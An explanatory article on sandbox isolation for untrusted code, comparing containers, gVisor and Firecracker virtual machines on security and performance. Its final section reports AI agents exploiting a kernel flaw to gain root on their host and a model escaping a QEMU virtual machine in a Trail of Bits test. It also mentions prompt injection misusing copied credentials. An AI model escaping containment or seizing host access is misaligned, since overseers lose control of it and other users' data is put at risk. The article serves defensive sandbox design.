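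In October 2026 a researcher gained root on the host from inside a Firecracker guest. According to iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout*, the flaw was in the host's networking code, which handles packets from guests, and not in Firecracker or KVM. The trusted computing base of a virtual machine therefore includes parts of the host's kernel outside the hypervisor. The researcher ran Firecracker as root and without the jailer, against its developers' advice. The jailer would have restricted the Firecracker process, but it might not have been enough against a flaw that gave access to the host's memory. Amazon said its own services were not affected.

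#### Is a virtual machine safer than gVisor?

*What is gVisor*, by the cloud company Northflank, argues that virtual machines offer broader, hardware-enforced protection against hostile code. gVisor's developers reply that a virtual machine's security depends on what the host exposes to it, and that code for emulating a device can be more complicated than a simple system call.

gVisor's own record has examples on both sides. It lists Januscape, a flaw in KVM that let a guest take over its host, among those that gVisor blocks. But of the three flaws that needed fixes in gVisor, it marks two as ones that a virtual machine would have prevented. Since the two designs fail in different places, the choice may depend more on practical matters. Firecracker needs access to the processor's virtualization features, which many rented machines do not provide, whereas gVisor can run without them.

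### What the isolation costs

A container is the cheapest of the three, because the host only has to start some processes and set up their namespaces. A virtual machine has to boot a kernel and set aside memory for it. Agache and colleagues measured this for Firecracker and two similar programs on a server with 48 processor cores:

| | Firecracker | Cloud Hypervisor | QEMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boot time that 99% of machines met, starting 50 at once | 146 ms | 158 ms | About 50 ms slower than Firecracker when both include setup |
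| Extra memory per virtual machine | 3 MB | 13 MB | 131 MB |
| Network speed into the guest, one connection | 15.6 Gb/s | 23.1 Gb/s | 23.8 Gb/s |

The boot times for Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor exclude setup. They all depend on a slimmed-down guest kernel, since the standard Ubuntu kernel took another 900 milliseconds. The network test reached 44.1 Gb/s without a virtual machine.

Memory overhead matters most when the virtual machines are small. A server with 1 TB of memory has room for about 8,000 Lambda programs of 128 MB each. Firecracker would need another 24 GB to run them, while QEMU would need about another terabyte. These figures exclude the memory that each guest kernel uses from the memory allocated to its virtual machine.

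Amazon keeps some virtual machines already booted because it found that a 125-millisecond boot was too long a wait for some customers. The number of spares it needs is the rate at which requests for new machines arrive multiplied by the boot time. At 100 requests a second, that is 100 × 0.125, or about 13.

Firecracker managed about 13,000 small reads a second from a disk capable of over 340,000, because it handled one request at a time. At the 99th percentile, a single 4 KB read took only 49 microseconds longer than without a virtual machine. These results are for version 0.20, and Amazon's engineers expected to improve the disk code. Firecracker had reached version 1.16 by October 2026, so current speeds may be quite different.

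In a virtual machine, the guest kernel handles most system calls without leaving the guest, so they should take about as long as on an ordinary computer. Memory access can be slower because addresses are translated twice. With four levels of page tables in both the guest and the host, an address that is not in the TLB can need 24 lookups instead of 4.

gVisor has to intercept every call, so, like page-table isolation, it slows programs that make many of them the most. If interception added one microsecond, a program that made a million calls per second of work would take twice as long. Programs that mostly calculate lose little, as Northflank notes, but a coding agent's tools may open thousands of small files. gVisor can save memory in return. A guest kernel often keeps its own copy of file data that the host has also cached, whereas the Sentry leaves more of this work to the host.

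Protecting against hardware leaks adds to the overhead of sharing a machine. For Lambda, Amazon turns off hyper-threading, a feature that lets two threads share a processor core, and avoids sharing files between virtual machines because of attacks like Flush+Reload.

### Containing capable AI agents

In August 2026 OpenAI reported that its agents had used a known kernel flaw to gain root on the machine hosting their container, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company's Own Systems*. That month the security company Trail of Bits reported in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* that an OpenAI model had escaped a virtual machine.

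OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company now requires high-risk or untrusted code from its models to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI recommends layers of isolation to others, including Firecracker and gVisor. The virtual machine that failed in Trail of Bits' test used QEMU. When Trail of Bits tested the model against Firecracker, the model froze the host but did not escape. Trail of Bits considers Firecracker a substantially harder target, but thinks the model might have succeeded with more time.

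Layers of isolation help only if they don't share a weakness. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of breaking each of two layers. If the chances are independent, the attacker gets through both 1% of the time, but if the same flaw breaks both layers, the attacker still gets through 10% of the time. Running a container inside another container adds little because both depend on the same kernel. With gVisor inside a virtual machine, an attacker would normally have to break the Sentry, then the guest kernel, and then Firecracker or the host code that serves it.

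OpenAI applies the same idea to the network. The sandbox and the surrounding cluster each have their own network controls, and neither set relies on the other. Services that the sandbox can still reach, such as a package repository, also need protection, because a compromised service could provide a way around both sets of controls.

Prompt patching removes the flaws that attackers can look up. The agents in OpenAI's case used a published flaw, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA recommended that organizations fix by 30 August. Trail of Bits now considers a fast-updating version of Linux a requirement, because fixes can take a long time to reach older versions. The host needs patches as much as the guest does, because nothing inside a guest could fix the flaw in the host's networking code. SUSE and Ubuntu were still preparing their updates for that flaw at the end of October. Amazon patches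 Lambda by replacing a host's entire software image, because it found that updating packages one by one left machines in different states.

Patching cannot stop an attack on a flaw that only the attacker knows about, but giving each agent a separate computer limits what the attack can reach. An agent that breaks out of its virtual machine will then find no other user's data on the computer, although it may still be able to attack other computers over the network. Trail of Bits also recommends limiting how long an agent can work, monitoring it, and giving it a fresh environment for each task, which removes anything an attacker left behind during the previous task.

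An agent can misuse a key inside its sandbox without escaping, so credentials need separate attention. A developer can keep valuable keys out of the sandbox, or issue a token that works for one project and expires within hours. If the developer copies their usual login token into a virtual machine, an attacker can misuse it through prompt injection even if Firecracker, KVM and the host's kernel have no flaws.
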